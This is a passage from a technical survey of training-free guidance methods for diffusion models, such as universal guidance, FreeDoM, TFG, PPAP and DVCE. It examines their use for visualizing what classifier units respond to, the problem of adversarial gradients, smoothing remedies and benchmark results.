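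1. Run the denoiser on x_t and compute the predicted clean image x̂₀.
2. Edit the noise prediction with the gradient g of a(x̂₀), as in plain guidance, to get ε̂. This is the forward part, and its strength w plays the role of λ.
3. Starting from Δ = 0, take m gradient steps on Δ that raise a(x̂₀ + Δ). Then subtract √(α/(1 − α)) Δ from ε̂. This is the backward part, and m = 0 switches it off.
4. Use ε̂ to take the sampler's usual step to an image x′ at the next, less noisy level α′.
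5. If repeats remain, return to level α by adding fresh noise z: x_t ← √(α/α′) x′ + √(1 − α/α′) z. This is self-recurrence.

With m = 0 and k = 1, the algorithm reduces to plain guidance. The terms "forward" and "backward" come from two methods for solving differential equations, not from forward and backward passes through a network.

### The backward part

Bansal and colleagues added the backward part because forward guidance sometimes gave realistic images that didn't match the request, and raising w made the sampler unstable. The backward part first looks for a better clean image, x̂₀ + Δ, and then asks which noise prediction would have produced it. The mixing formula gives

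x_t = √α (x̂₀ + Δ) + √(1 − α) ε̃

and solving for ε̃ gives ε̃ = ε − √(α/(1 − α)) Δ, the correction in step 3. The inner steps are cheap because they run only the classifier.

The inner steps are also ordinary activation maximization, started from x̂₀ instead of random pixels. The gradient never passes through the denoiser, so the covariance doesn't filter it, and Δ can be faint speckle that raises a(x) without depicting anything. Only the small number of inner steps and the later denoiser passes limit this speckle. In the one-dimensional example, enough inner steps always move the predicted value to exactly 2, the peak of a(x). The finished sample is then 2 on every run, the same result as a search that ignores the data.

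Later denoiser passes give more protection early in the run than late. The corrected noise prediction contains a negative copy of Δ, which cancels most of the change when the sampler mixes the noise back in. What reaches the next image is

(√α′ − √(α(1 − α′)/(1 − α))) Δ

A step from α = 0.50 to α′ = 0.55 adds about 7% of Δ to the image, and the denoiser then has many more passes to remove it. At the last step α′ is 1, so the second term vanishes and all of Δ goes into the finished image with no denoiser pass after it. Switching off the backward part for the last few steps would prevent this, though patterns from earlier steps might still survive. In a latent diffusion model, Δ changes the compressed code rather than the pixels, so the decoder limits what Δ can add.

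### Repeated noising

Even with both parts in place, Bansal and colleagues often got images with obvious artifacts. Lowering the strength didn't solve this, because for complex objectives, sometimes no setting gave both a realistic image and a good match. They therefore borrowed self-recurrence from image restoration methods such as RePaint, which fills in missing parts of pictures. The weights in step 5 return x_t to exactly the amount of noise the denoiser expects at level α.

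He, Murata and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, interpret the repeats as a form of Langevin dynamics. For small steps one can check this directly. Let δ = (α′ − α)/α, and let s be the guided gradient, ∇log p_t(x_t) + w g. A DDIM step adds (δ/2)(x_t + s) to the image. Adding noise shrinks the image by δ/2 and contributes √δ z. Together they give

x_t ← x_t + (δ/2) s + √δ z

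which is a Langevin step of size η = δ/2. Many repeats at one level would thus draw samples from a density proportional to p_t(x_t) exp(w a(x̂₀)). At high noise this is the wrong density, because it relies on the classifier's response to an average image. As α approaches 1, however, x̂₀ becomes the image itself and the density becomes the intended target.

Repeated noising can undo some of the bias of the guided step. In the one-dimensional example, plain guidance with many small steps gave samples with mean 2.31 and standard deviation 0.007. With k = 10 and no backward part, the mean is 1.85 and the standard deviation 0.29, close to the correct 1.82 and 0.30. Repeated noising works less well on real images, where ten short Langevin steps can adjust texture and contrast but are unlikely to turn a picture of a goldfish into a picture of a baguette once the layout has settled. Because each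 repeat adds fresh noise, the starting noise no longer determines the finished image, even with DDIM.

### What the original experiments show

Bansal and colleagues tried the algorithm on Stable Diffusion and on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels. These were their settings:

| Diffusion model | Guiding network | Strength w | Repeats k | Backward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
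| Stable Diffusion | CLIP, matching a text | 10 | 8 | no |
| Stable Diffusion | CLIP, matching a style image | 6 | 6 | no |
| Stable Diffusion | segmentation network | 400 | 10 | no |
| Stable Diffusion | object detector | 100 | 3 | no |
| Stable Diffusion | face recognition | 20,000 | 2 | no |
| ImageNet model | CLIP, matching a text | 2 or 5 | 5 or 10 | no |
| ImageNet model | object detector | 100 | 3 | with and without |

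On Stable Diffusion, forward guidance with repeats was enough for every task. In most of these tasks, a text prompt also specified the content, so less depended on the guiding network. Backward guidance helped when an object detector guided the ImageNet model, which received no text, to place given objects in given boxes. Forward guidance alone produced realistic pictures with the wrong objects or positions, and adding backward guidance corrected both. The main illustration of repeated noising is a picture guided by a segmentation map, which looks more coherent with 4 and 10 repeats than with one.

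Nearly all of this evidence consists of selected pictures, without success rates or FID. It is also of little help in judging how the method would visualize an ordinary classifier trained on clean images. The only experiment with a class label on the ImageNet model used Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which was trained on noisy images, and applied it directly to x_t rather than to the predicted clean image. Other guidance terms were active at the same time. CLIP and the object detector are closer to the ordinary case because they were trained on clean images, but neither test used guidance to increase a single class output or internal unit.

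The guidance strengths span four orders of magnitude because the objectives have different scales, and Bansal and colleagues say that each guiding network needs its own settings. Someone visualizing hundreds of units may have to tune the strength for each one.

### The cost of the repeats

With 50 sampling steps and k = 10, universal guidance needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes through the denoiser, compared with 50 of each for plain guidance. Backward guidance adds 500m evaluations each of the classifier and its gradient. Memory use doesn't grow with k, because each repeat can discard the previous one's intermediate results.

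Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) timed the public code for universal guidance in *FreeDoM*. It took about 40 minutes to produce one 512 by 512 pixel image on a consumer graphics card, while their own method took 84 seconds. The style experiments with universal guidance used only six repeats, so repeats alone can't explain the nearly thirtyfold difference. The public code probably also ran more sampling steps.

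### Two cheaper relatives

FreeDoM drops the backward part and repeats only some of the steps. Yu and colleagues found that plain guidance with 100 steps worked well for a diffusion model of faces but often failed for one trained on ImageNet. When the target was an orange, for example, the ImageNet model produced an unrelated image. Repeated noising helped, but mainly in the middle of the run. Early on, x̂₀ is too blurred to give useful guidance, and near the end the picture hardly changes. FreeDoM therefore repeats steps only in the middle stage. The user has to find where this stage starts and ends by experiment for each diffusion model. Using k = 10 for only 20 of 50 steps, rather than all of them, reduces the number of denoiser passes from 500 to 230.

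Yu and colleagues also report that FreeDoM matches a given painting style better than universal guidance does. But they measured style by the quantity that FreeDoM itself minimizes, while universal guidance optimized a different one, so the comparison favors FreeDoM. They acknowledge that FreeDoM controls fine structure poorly on varied images, which could matter for a unit that responds to a particular arrangement of edges.

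Manifold-preserving guidance, the method of He and colleagues, saves computation elsewhere. It takes the gradient with respect to x̂₀ only, so nothing has to pass back through the denoiser:

x′ = √α′ (x̂₀ + c ∇a(x̂₀)) + √(1 − α′) ε_θ(x_t, t)

where c is a step size. This resembles the backward part with m = 1, except that the noise prediction stays as it was. In the step from α = 0.50 to α′ = 0.55, about 74% of the change therefore reaches the next image, rather than 7%.

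The name refers to the idea that realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. He et al. prove that if the gradient points along this surface, the next noisy image stays among those the denoiser can handle, assuming a perfect denoiser and a flat surface. This condition on the gradient is hard to meet with ordinary classifiers, so the method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image to a small code and rebuilds it. One version applies the classifier to the rebuilt image, so that the gradient passes through the autoencoder, and another changes the code directly. A latent diffusion model already works on such a code.

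In a test on faces, a face-recognition network guided the sampler toward a reference person. An image took 3.4 seconds without guidance, 5.8 seconds with the simplest version of manifold-preserving guidance and 10.7 seconds with FreeDoM. The simplest version matched the reference best but had the worst realism score of the methods tested. The version that changes the autoencoder's latent code was almost as realistic as unguided sampling but matched the reference slightly less closely than FreeDoM. So the autoencoder seems to filter the gradient but also to weaken the objective's effect.

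### One framework and a benchmark

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *TFG* that all these methods are one algorithm, training-free guidance, with different settings, though their account of manifold-preserving guidance leaves out the autoencoder. The settings are the strength of the gradient through the denoiser, the strength of the steps on x̂₀ alone, the number of those steps, the number of repeats, and the amount of noise used to smooth the objective. Users can then search over these settings instead of choosing a method.

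Their benchmark is more relevant to visualization than the original experiments. It uses ordinary classifiers to guide diffusion models toward all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and four ImageNet classes: roundworm, Kuvasz (a dog breed), hamster and tandem bicycle. A separate classifier judges the results, so fooling the guiding classifier isn't enough. In the main comparison every method ran for 100 steps without repeats, and Ye and colleagues tuned the settings for accuracy:

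| Method | Gradient through the denoiser | Steps on x̂₀ alone | CIFAR-10: accuracy / FID | ImageNet: accuracy / FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | yes | no | 50.1% / 172 | 38.8% / 193 |
| FreeDoM | yes | no | 34.8% / 135 | 19.7% / 200 |
| Manifold-preserving guidance | no | yes | 38.0% / 88.3 | 6.8% / 239 |
| Universal guidance | yes | yes | 45.9% / 94.2 | 25.5% / 205 |
| TFG | yes | yes | 52.0% / 91.7 | 40.9% / 176 |

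The first two rows show why a gap of 10 or 20 points in this table is weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another. Without repeats, FreeDoM and the method of Chung and colleagues are the same algorithm, according to Ye and colleagues' own theorem. Yet their accuracies differ by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet, which must come from the strength schedule, the tuning or the code. Universal guidance includes Chung's method as a special case but still scored lower, perhaps because the settings chosen for it always give its two parts equal strengths. Manifold-preserving guidance trails by more than 20 points on ImageNet, as one would expect if filtering by the denoiser matters more for varied images.

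The effect of repeated noising is easier to judge, because Ye and colleagues varied it within one method. TFG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.0% with one repeat, 66.8% with two and 77.1% with four, compared with 85% for guidance with a noise-trained classifier. FID improved from 91.7 to 73.9. On ImageNet, the same increases in repeats raised accuracy from 40.9% to 52.3% and then 59.8%, with a small improvement in FID. Adding repeats or inner steps helped up to about four of each, but FID worsened when either number reached about ten. Ye and colleagues suggest that each repeat removes old errors but adds new ones from the current guidance.

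Four repeats take four times as long, though, which is enough time for four separate runs. If runs succeeded 40.9% of the time for every ImageNet class, at least one of four independent runs would succeed in 88% of cases. The true figure is lower because some classes are harder than others, but the benchmark doesn't rule out that separate runs work better than repeats. Repeats make more sense when every image has to be good, for instance when a researcher wants a representative set of samples for a unit.

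For both kinds of gradient, a strength that increases as the noise falls did better than a constant one, which did better than a decreasing one. This agrees with the earlier argument that a constant λ is too strong at the start. The best settings also varied between classes of the same classifier. On CIFAR-10, the best strength for the gradient through the denoiser ranged from 0.25 to 4.

Ye and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty comes from the classifier. They took a noise-trained classifier, set its noise-level input to "clean" for every image, and applied it to x̂₀ like an ordinary classifier. With the same sampling procedure, the images were much less messy than those from a classifier trained without noise. This makes the ImageNet class experiment of Bansal and colleagues even less informative about ordinary classifiers.

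### Work since 2025

Researchers still use universal guidance outside image generation. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) applies it to crystals and omits TFG's smoothing, on the grounds that repeated noising already averages the gradient over random variations. *TFG-Flow* (2025) extends the framework to flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) adds a correction meant to keep the sampler's images realistic. In one comparison on class labels, it improved TFG's FID from 114.1 to 102.7 and accuracy from 55.8% to 61.5%.

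A newer benchmark, in Lee and Lee's *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), shows how much can go wrong without lowering accuracy. Lee and Lee conditioned class-conditional diffusion models on one of 30 kinds of bird, such as a hummingbird, and used an ordinary classifier to steer each image toward one of 143 species. They measured accuracy with a second classifier, and FID against real photographs of the species. They used plain guidance for the main experiment and report the same ranking of diffusion models with FreeDoM.

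Most denoisers predict the noise, and computing the clean-image estimate x̂₀ from that prediction multiplies any error by √((1 − α)/α), which is about 10 at α = 0.01. Some newer models predict the clean image directly. At an equal accuracy of about 26.6%, a model that predicts the clean image had an FID of 32.9, compared with 38.1 for one that predicts the noise. Under stronger guidance, the noise-predicting model reached higher accuracy (29.6% against 26.0%) by repeating similar poses against dark backgrounds, while the other model kept more variety. A researcher could mistake such a repeated background for something the classifier responds to.

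The amplification formula alone doesn't establish the explanation, because noise is also easier to predict when there is a lot of it. Comparing the image models doesn't establish it either, because they also differed in architecture and some worked on compressed codes. A toy experiment provides better evidence because its networks differed only in whether they predicted clean data or noise. With data on two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space, 93.3% of guided samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, compared with 0.5% when it predicted noise.

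The bird results also show that the guidance is still weak. Each image counts for one species at most, so a sampler given only the kind of bird could score no more than 30/143, or 21%. With guidance, the scores were between 26% and 30%. When Ye and colleagues tried four bird species with a model that wasn't given the kind of bird, TFG reached 1.27%, and 2.24% with four repeats.

There is less evidence about internal units, and it is discouraging. *REPA-G* (2026) tested TFG with the visual features of a reference image as the target instead of a class label, and TFG failed to produce even recognizable variations of the reference. But matching a whole set of features is harder than raising one unit, and *REPA-G* proposes a competing method. Neither this failure nor the good results on class labels show whether universal guidance works for single units.

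## Why ordinary classifiers give misleading gradients, and how to steady them

The predicted clean image x̂₀ lets an ordinary classifier recognize what a noisy image contains. But guidance depends on the classifier's gradient, which can point toward an invisible change even when the network classifies the image correctly. Shen and colleagues blame such adversarial gradients for the failed "indigo bird" run, in which the loss ended low but no bird appeared.

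This failure is worse for visualization than for image generation because it is harder to detect. Someone who asked for an indigo bird can see that it's missing, but someone trying to find out what an internal unit responds to doesn't know in advance what the image should show, and the activation is high whether the run succeeded or failed.

### Smoothness

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of smoothness. Take a loss ℓ whose absolute value never exceeds C but which may otherwise be as jagged as one likes, and average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

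ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε)]

The averaged loss is Lipschitz with constant

L = (C/σ) √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 C/σ

In words, moving the image by a distance d changes ℓ̂ by at most L times d. The gradient of ℓ̂ is smooth too, changing by at most 2C/σ² times the distance moved. (The published statement has σ in place of σ², but the integrals in its proof give σ².) Both bounds follow from a formula for the gradient,

∇ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε) ε] / σ

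which contains the values of ℓ but not its slope. A spike much narrower than σ therefore hardly affects it.

Training a classifier on noisy images pushes it toward this kind of average, because each photograph appears with many different samples of noise. Ordinary training doesn't limit the slope in this way. Replacing x_t with x̂₀ removes the noise from the classifier's input but doesn't smooth the classifier.

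However, the theorem doesn't rule out adversarial gradients in a noise-trained classifier. The usual classification loss, the negative log-probability of the class, has no upper bound C. The guarantee is also loose in high dimensions. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, moves the image by a distance of 3.9. Even at σ = 1, the bound allows the loss to change by 3.1C over that distance, more than its whole range.

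Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and followed classifier gradients for 1,000 steps toward the classes "cock" and "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. The accumulated gradients of a classifier trained on noisy images resembled the bird, while those of an ordinary ResNet-50 showed nothing recognizable. The most vivid pictures came from an adversarially robust classifier, trained on images deliberately altered to fool it.

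*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) reports a related fault. Classifiers were given a diffusion model's predictions of the clean image, computed from almost pure noise. These predictions hold no information about the class, so a classifier should assign every class the same probability, but classifiers with ordinary training favored some classes. Early in a guided run, when the predicted image is still an uninformative blur, the gradient can therefore reflect this bias.

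### Accurate answers with unsteady gradients

Vaeth and colleagues measured how much the clean prediction, x̂₀, helps. They trained a MobileNetV3, a small standard network, to recognize female faces in clean 64-by-64-pixel photographs from the CelebA collection. Using x̂₀ restored this classifier's accuracy. For comparison, they trained a second copy on photographs with noise from all 400 levels of the diffusion model.

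To test the gradients, they took one photograph and one array of noise, and mixed them at two neighbouring noise levels. The two noisy images are then almost the same, and a well-behaved classifier should give similar gradients g for both. Their measure of instability is

S = ‖g_t − g_{t−1}‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

When S is large, the direction of guidance jumps from one sampling step to the next, and successive guidance updates can partly cancel. Giving the classifier x̂₀ instead of the noisy image restored its accuracy and made S much lower, but S stayed higher than for the noise-trained copy, so the gradients were still less steady.

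Unsteady gradients can also make the sampler less accurate. Shen and colleagues derive an error bound for DDIM that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the guided noise prediction, so the sampler may need more steps to reach the same accuracy when the classifier's gradients change sharply.

### A moving average over the steps

The cheapest remedy is to average the gradient over time. The sampler keeps an array v, starts it at zero, updates it at every step, and follows v instead of g:

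v ← βv + (1 − β)g

This takes no additional denoiser pass and changes neither the classifier nor the objective. With β = 0.99, the instability measure came close to that of the noise-trained classifier, especially in the less noisy half of the levels. But part of this improvement follows from the update rule itself, because v changes at each step by (1 − β)(g − v), only a hundredth of the gap between g and v, however erratic g is.

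Vaeth and colleagues also tried a rule based on Adam, a training algorithm. The rule divides each pixel's averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of that pixel's squared gradients. Stability worsened as the noise rose, because the division magnifies differences between small gradients. In sampling, FID also rose faster with guidance strength than it did for the noise-trained classifier.

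The sampling tests are better evidence than S because smoothing doesn't automatically improve their scores. For each setting, Vaeth and colleagues generated 50,176 small face images and compared them with real photographs of women. The moving average with β = 0.99 reached an FID of 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier at any guidance strength they tried. With strong enough guidance, the clean prediction without averaging also produced faces that the classifier labeled female, so for this easy attribute, averaging improved a method that already worked.

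They repeated the test on artificial pictures of three kinds of sports ball, with baseballs as the target. Guidance with x̂₀ and the moving average raised the share of samples that counted as baseballs from 29.6% without guidance to 91.1%, and lowered the FID against the dataset's baseball pictures from 155.2 to 18.5. In a third test, they steered a public diffusion model of 256-by-256-pixel faces. More than 99% of 1,024 samples counted as female, and the FID against photographs of women improved by 7.5 points.

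The percentages come from the same classifier that guided the sampler, so adversarial changes would raise them just as real ones would. The FID scores don't depend on that classifier, so they deserve more weight. None of the three tests involved an internal unit or a class from a long list such as ImageNet's, where the prior seldom produces the target by chance.

The value of β also has to suit the number of steps. Since v starts at zero, a constant gradient reaches 63% of its full strength after 100 steps with β = 0.99, but only 39% after 50. A 50-step sampler with this setting would never apply the full guidance, and its last steps would still use gradients from the blurred early predictions.

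### Averaging over altered copies

One can also average over different versions of the same predicted image. Shen and colleagues alter x̂₀ in K random ways, by shifting it, resizing it, changing its colours or blanking out a patch, and average the gradients:

g = (1/K) Σ ∇a(T_k(x̂₀))

Here T_k is the k-th alteration, and the gradient is again taken with respect to x_t. Shifting the image by a few pixels removes the effect of a speckle pattern that relies on exact pixel positions, but leaves a bird recognizable. Averaging over Gaussian noise would match the theorem more directly, but the noise varies separately in every pixel value, and Shen and colleagues judge that a good average would take an impractical number of copies. The alterations have only a few adjustable parameters, so a small sample covers them better.

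In the experiment with random backgrounds, ten alterations were enough for the colour and shape of the bird to appear in ResNet-50's gradients. They also added little time. With CLIP as the guiding network, a sampling step took 0.541 seconds without alterations, 0.571 with ten and 0.625 with thirty. Most of this time is spent on the denoiser, which runs once for all the copies. The alterations would add more time with a large classifier.

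The classifier's weights stay the same, but the objective becomes the unit's average response to altered copies of the image. If a unit responds to one particular shade of red, random color changes weaken the evidence of that preference. Random shifts do the same for a unit that responds only in one part of the image, and blanked-out patches favor images that repeat a feature in several places. It's safer to leave out any alteration that might change the feature the unit responds to.

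### Adapting the step size

Shen and colleagues combine the alterations with a rule for the strength of each step, based on the Polyak step size from optimization theory. Polyak's rule divides the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by the squared length of the gradient. The lowest possible loss is unknown here, so they put the length of the noise prediction in place of the gap. With g now as the gradient of the loss, the sampler takes its usual step to x′ and then corrects it:

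x′ ← x′ − η (‖ε_θ‖ / ‖g‖²) g

The correction has length η‖ε_θ‖/‖g‖, so a weaker gradient produces a larger correction. This helps when the sampler would otherwise produce something other than the target. In one example, the unguided faces mostly looked to the right, and FreeDoM could make them look to the left within 50 steps only with the Polyak step.

The clearest test of the step size comes from human motion, where the objective was for a figure to avoid obstacles and end at a given position. No neural network computes this objective, so Shen and colleagues left out the random alterations and changed only the step size. For jogging figures, the mean squared distance from the target fell from 34.95 with FreeDoM to 2.93 with the new step size.

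For images, Shen and colleagues report results only for the two techniques together. They used one version of CLIP to steer a diffusion model trained on ImageNet toward text descriptions, and a larger version to score the results. The combination scored 27.7, against 25.9 for FreeDoM and 25.7 for universal guidance. The two versions probably share some weaknesses, so the scores are only a partly independent test. Shen and colleagues also say that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

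The Polyak step is especially risky for internal units, because many of them are inactive on most images and have a gradient of almost zero there. The step divides by the size of the gradient, so it becomes very large in a nearly arbitrary direction. It therefore needs an upper limit, or the guidance vector needs a fixed length, as in Ren and colleagues' method.

### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

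*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network alongside the classifier. Its method, DVCE, slightly alters a photograph to move it into another class, as DiME does. It adds noise up to the middle of 200 levels, then guides the sampler through x̂₀. With an ordinary Swin transformer as the classifier, a photograph of a ladybird was classified as a weevil with 99% confidence after hardly any visible change.

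Robust classifiers don't have this problem to the same degree, but they are less accurate than the best ordinary ones, and explaining them wouldn't explain the ordinary ones. DVCE therefore combines two gradients. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under study and w the gradient of a robust classifier for the same class. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the sampler follows w. Otherwise it projects w onto the cone of all directions within 30° of v, which gives the direction

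u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. Any direction inside the cone still raises the output of the classifier under study, at no less than cos 30° ≈ 87% of the fastest possible rate for a small step. The second network adds to the running time. A batch of six images took five minutes on one graphics card, compared with three minutes without the projection.

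The robust classifier, rather than the one under study, may determine the picture. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angles between the two classifiers' gradients while DVCE worked on 100 images, and 97.73% of the angles exceeded 60°. Large angles are expected, because two random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but they mean that w hardly ever lies inside the cone and that the two gradients have little in common. When Farid and colleagues used the robust classifier alone, the pictures looked much the same. They conclude that one can't attribute DVCE's changes solely to the classifier it is meant to explain.

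The formula gives v, which comes from the classifier under study, a weight of 0.87 and the robust part a weight of 0.5. If v is mostly speckle, though, later denoiser passes remove much of it, and the robust part supplies most of what a person sees despite its smaller weight.

Augustin and colleagues anticipated this worry and chose an angle of 30° to stay close to v. They didn't go smaller because angles of 15° or less often produced no features of the new class. They also paired three ordinary classifiers with three robust ones. For each ordinary classifier, changing the robust partner altered the picture about as much as changing the random noise did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all three robust networks had learned the same classes and had been made robust in a similar way, so their gradients may be similar.

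The "Granny Smith" class provides a better reply, because there the classifier under study seems to have some influence. When Augustin and colleagues explained the robust ResNet-50 itself, the pictures of these apples contained writing, which the network had evidently learned to associate with the class. The writing didn't appear when the same network served as the partner for two ordinary classifiers. This is a single class with a few pictures, though, and the quantitative tests of DVCE don't help, because they used explanations of the robust classifier, which needs no projection.

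On this evidence, a DVCE picture shows something that both classifiers assign to the target class, and the robust one probably contributes more of the visible detail. The method also works only for class outputs, because an internal unit of one network has no counterpart in another that could supply a robust gradient.

### Filtering with the diffusion model

Farid and colleagues replace the robust classifier with the diffusion model itself. A conditional denoiser can predict the noise with and without a class label or text prompt, and the difference between the two predictions shows how the diffusion model would change the image to fit the label or prompt. At each position of the latent code, the method keeps the classifier's gradient if its angle to this difference is below a threshold of about 50°, and otherwise sets it to zero.

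Farid and colleagues tested the filter with ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It reduced the share of images that moved to the requested class from 98.4% to 83.1%, but improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0. Many of the lost successes were probably adversarial. They also tried searching the latent code directly, without a diffusion model, and obtained only imperceptible changes, which suggests that a decoder alone gives little protection.

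The filter is awkward for visualization because it needs a label or a prompt, which is what the researcher hopes to discover when studying an internal unit. Even for a class output, the filter may remove evidence that the classifier uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. DVCE had revealed several such cases, such as human hands and faces in pictures of the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in the training photographs. A filter would keep the hands only if the diffusion model had learned the same association.

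### Retraining for noise

The remaining option is to change the classifier. *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* presents PPAP, which divides the noise levels into five or ten ranges and trains one expert for each. Each expert keeps most of the original weights frozen and learns small corrections to them. Ten experts for ResNet-50 add 14.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 25.5 million in the original network.

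The training needs no labelled photographs. The diffusion model generates 500,000 images, and the original classifier assigns class probabilities to each one. An expert learns to predict the same probabilities from a noisy version of the image. The experts share 300,000 training steps of 256 images each. Guidance then takes less compute, because an expert takes x_t directly as input and the gradient doesn't have to pass through the denoiser.

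The following results are for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels and sampled in 250 steps with random target classes. The inception score rises when images are varied and a standard classifier can identify them confidently.

| Guiding network, based on ResNet-50 | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.97 | 40.34 |
| original, applied to x_t | 29.03 | 39.79 |
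| original, applied to x̂₀ | 28.81 | 39.80 |
| one network trained on all noise levels, with labels | 38.15 | 31.29 |
| PPAP, ten experts | 21.00 | 57.38 |
| five fully retrained experts, with labels | 16.37 | 81.47 |

Guidance through x̂₀ did no better here than no guidance. That doesn't hold in general, since Ye and colleagues got useful results from ordinary classifiers on four ImageNet classes after tuning the guidance strengths. Training on noise evidently doesn't guarantee good guidance either. The single noise-trained network did worse than no guidance, although it helped with a 25-step sampler, lowering FID from 40.2 to 30.4.

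DiffAug instead adds a random amount of noise to a training photograph, removes it with one denoiser pass, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label, alongside the usual training. This teaches the classifier to handle the blurred images it receives during guidance. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changes. For ResNet-50, it is 75.95% with DiffAug and 76.15% without.

Sastry and colleagues found that gradients taken through the denoiser looked like the object in the photograph, and they traced this to the denoiser's derivative rather than to the new training. They explain this with the covariance filter described earlier. The finding is another reason to keep the derivative, but it also shows the risk of reading too much into a gradient that looks meaningful, since some of its meaning comes from the diffusion model.

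The guidance experiments used separately trained networks that receive both x_t and x̂₀, rather than the DiffAug classifiers. These networks reached 36.1% accuracy on noisy ImageNet pictures, compared with 33.8% for networks that receive only x_t, and improved the FID of guided samples from 5.44 to 5.24. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier.

### What a retrained network can show

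Retraining is open to the same objection as DVCE, that the pictures reflect a different network from the original classifier. PPAP partly addresses this by training its experts to reproduce the original classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. But the experts can't always rely on the same features to produce those outputs. In a preliminary experiment, the PPAP researchers retrained ResNet-50 separately for five noise ranges and steered the sampler toward "husky" with one version at a time. The version for the noisiest range produced the outline of a husky without the details, while the version for the cleanest range produced hairy texture without a proper dog. Heavy noise hides fur, so a network trained on it has to rely on shape. If the original classifier recognizes huskies by their fur, the outline in the finished picture mostly reflects what the noisy-range expert had to learn.

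Imitating the original network also seems to reduce image quality somewhat. With the same lightweight retraining and 25 sampling steps, five experts trained on the original network's outputs for generated images reached an FID of 29.7. Five trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and so less closely tied to the original network, reached a better FID of 20.3.

The objection is stronger for internal units, because PPAP's training matches only the class probabilities, and an internal unit may change its role while the output stays the same. One could instead train an expert to reproduce the activation of a chosen unit, much as PPAP does with the numerical output of a depth estimator, but this would require new training for every unit or group of units. DiffAug trains its ResNet-50 from scratch without matching it to an existing classifier, so similar accuracy doesn't show whether any particular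 unit of that classifier has a counterpart in the new network.

A researcher can still test a picture made with a substitute network on the original one. If the original unit responds much more strongly to it than to unguided samples, the picture contains something that the unit detects. Painting over the supposed feature should then lower the activation, while painting over an equally large part of the background should not. Painting over parts of the picture also works as a check when the original network guided it, and can reveal that the guidance raised the activation adversarially, which can't be seen from the activation alone. The check can't find a feature that guidance from the substitute never added to the picture.

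## Optimizing the starting noise through the whole sampler

A deterministic sampler such as DDIM turns each array of starting noise z into one finished image, G(z). Guidance relies on an estimate of that image while the sampler is still running. One can instead run the sampler to the end, apply the classifier to the finished image, and use the gradient to look for better starting noise:

z ← z + η ∇a(G(z))

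This method computes the gradient with respect to the starting noise z. Each update requires a complete run of the sampler and backpropagation through every step, but the classifier's input is the finished image rather than the blurred average x̂₀.

This also removes the approximation that made guidance overshoot in the one-dimensional example. If z is drawn with probability proportional to φ(z) exp(λ a(G(z))), where φ is the density of standard Gaussian noise, then the images G(z) follow the target q(x) = p(x) exp(λ a(x)) / Z exactly. This holds because the sampler turns φ into the prior p, and the other factor depends only on the finished image. Langevin dynamics on z would produce such samples, given enough time. Most methods instead maximize a(G(z)), often with some restriction on z. Whether the result looks realistic then depends on the path the search takes and on how far z moves from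 ordinary noise.

### How the sampler's derivative filters the gradient

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the finished image with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is Jᵀ∇a(x), so a small update moves the image by η J Jᵀ ∇a(x). J is a product with one factor for each sampling step. For a DDIM step from α to α′, Tweedie's formula gives the factor

√((1 − α′)/(1 − α)) I + c Cov[x₀ | x_t]

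where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive number that depends only on the two noise levels. This is the covariance that filters the gradient once in a guided step, and here it acts at every noise level. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, derive the corresponding result for diffusion models and the closely related flow models. They argue that it keeps the search close to realistic images.

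This effect can be strong. Suppose images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s in some direction. An ideal sampler multiplies the noise in that direction by s, so J Jᵀ multiplies the classifier's gradient by s². If s is 1 for a broad change of shape and 0.01 for a faint speckle, and the classifier's gradient is equally large in both directions, the shape changes 10,000 times as fast as the speckle.

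In one demonstration, Ben-Hamu and colleagues conditioned a flow model on the class "bulbul" (a songbird) and optimized its starting noise to match 90% of the pixels of a target photograph. The intermediate images showed other kinds of bulbul rather than blends of two photographs.

They describe the derivative as projecting the gradient onto realistic directions, which is a little too strong. As they also note, an ideal sampler is invertible, so every image, including every adversarial one, has its own starting noise. The filter makes speckle slow to appear but doesn't exclude it. In the example above, a speckle of size 0.1 requires moving z ten standard deviations in one direction, which a long enough search can do. The theory also assumes a perfectly trained model.

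### Fitting the gradient into memory

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every denoiser pass. Wallace and colleagues, who introduced DOODL, estimate that storing these results for a typical 50-step run of a large diffusion model takes nearly a terabyte.

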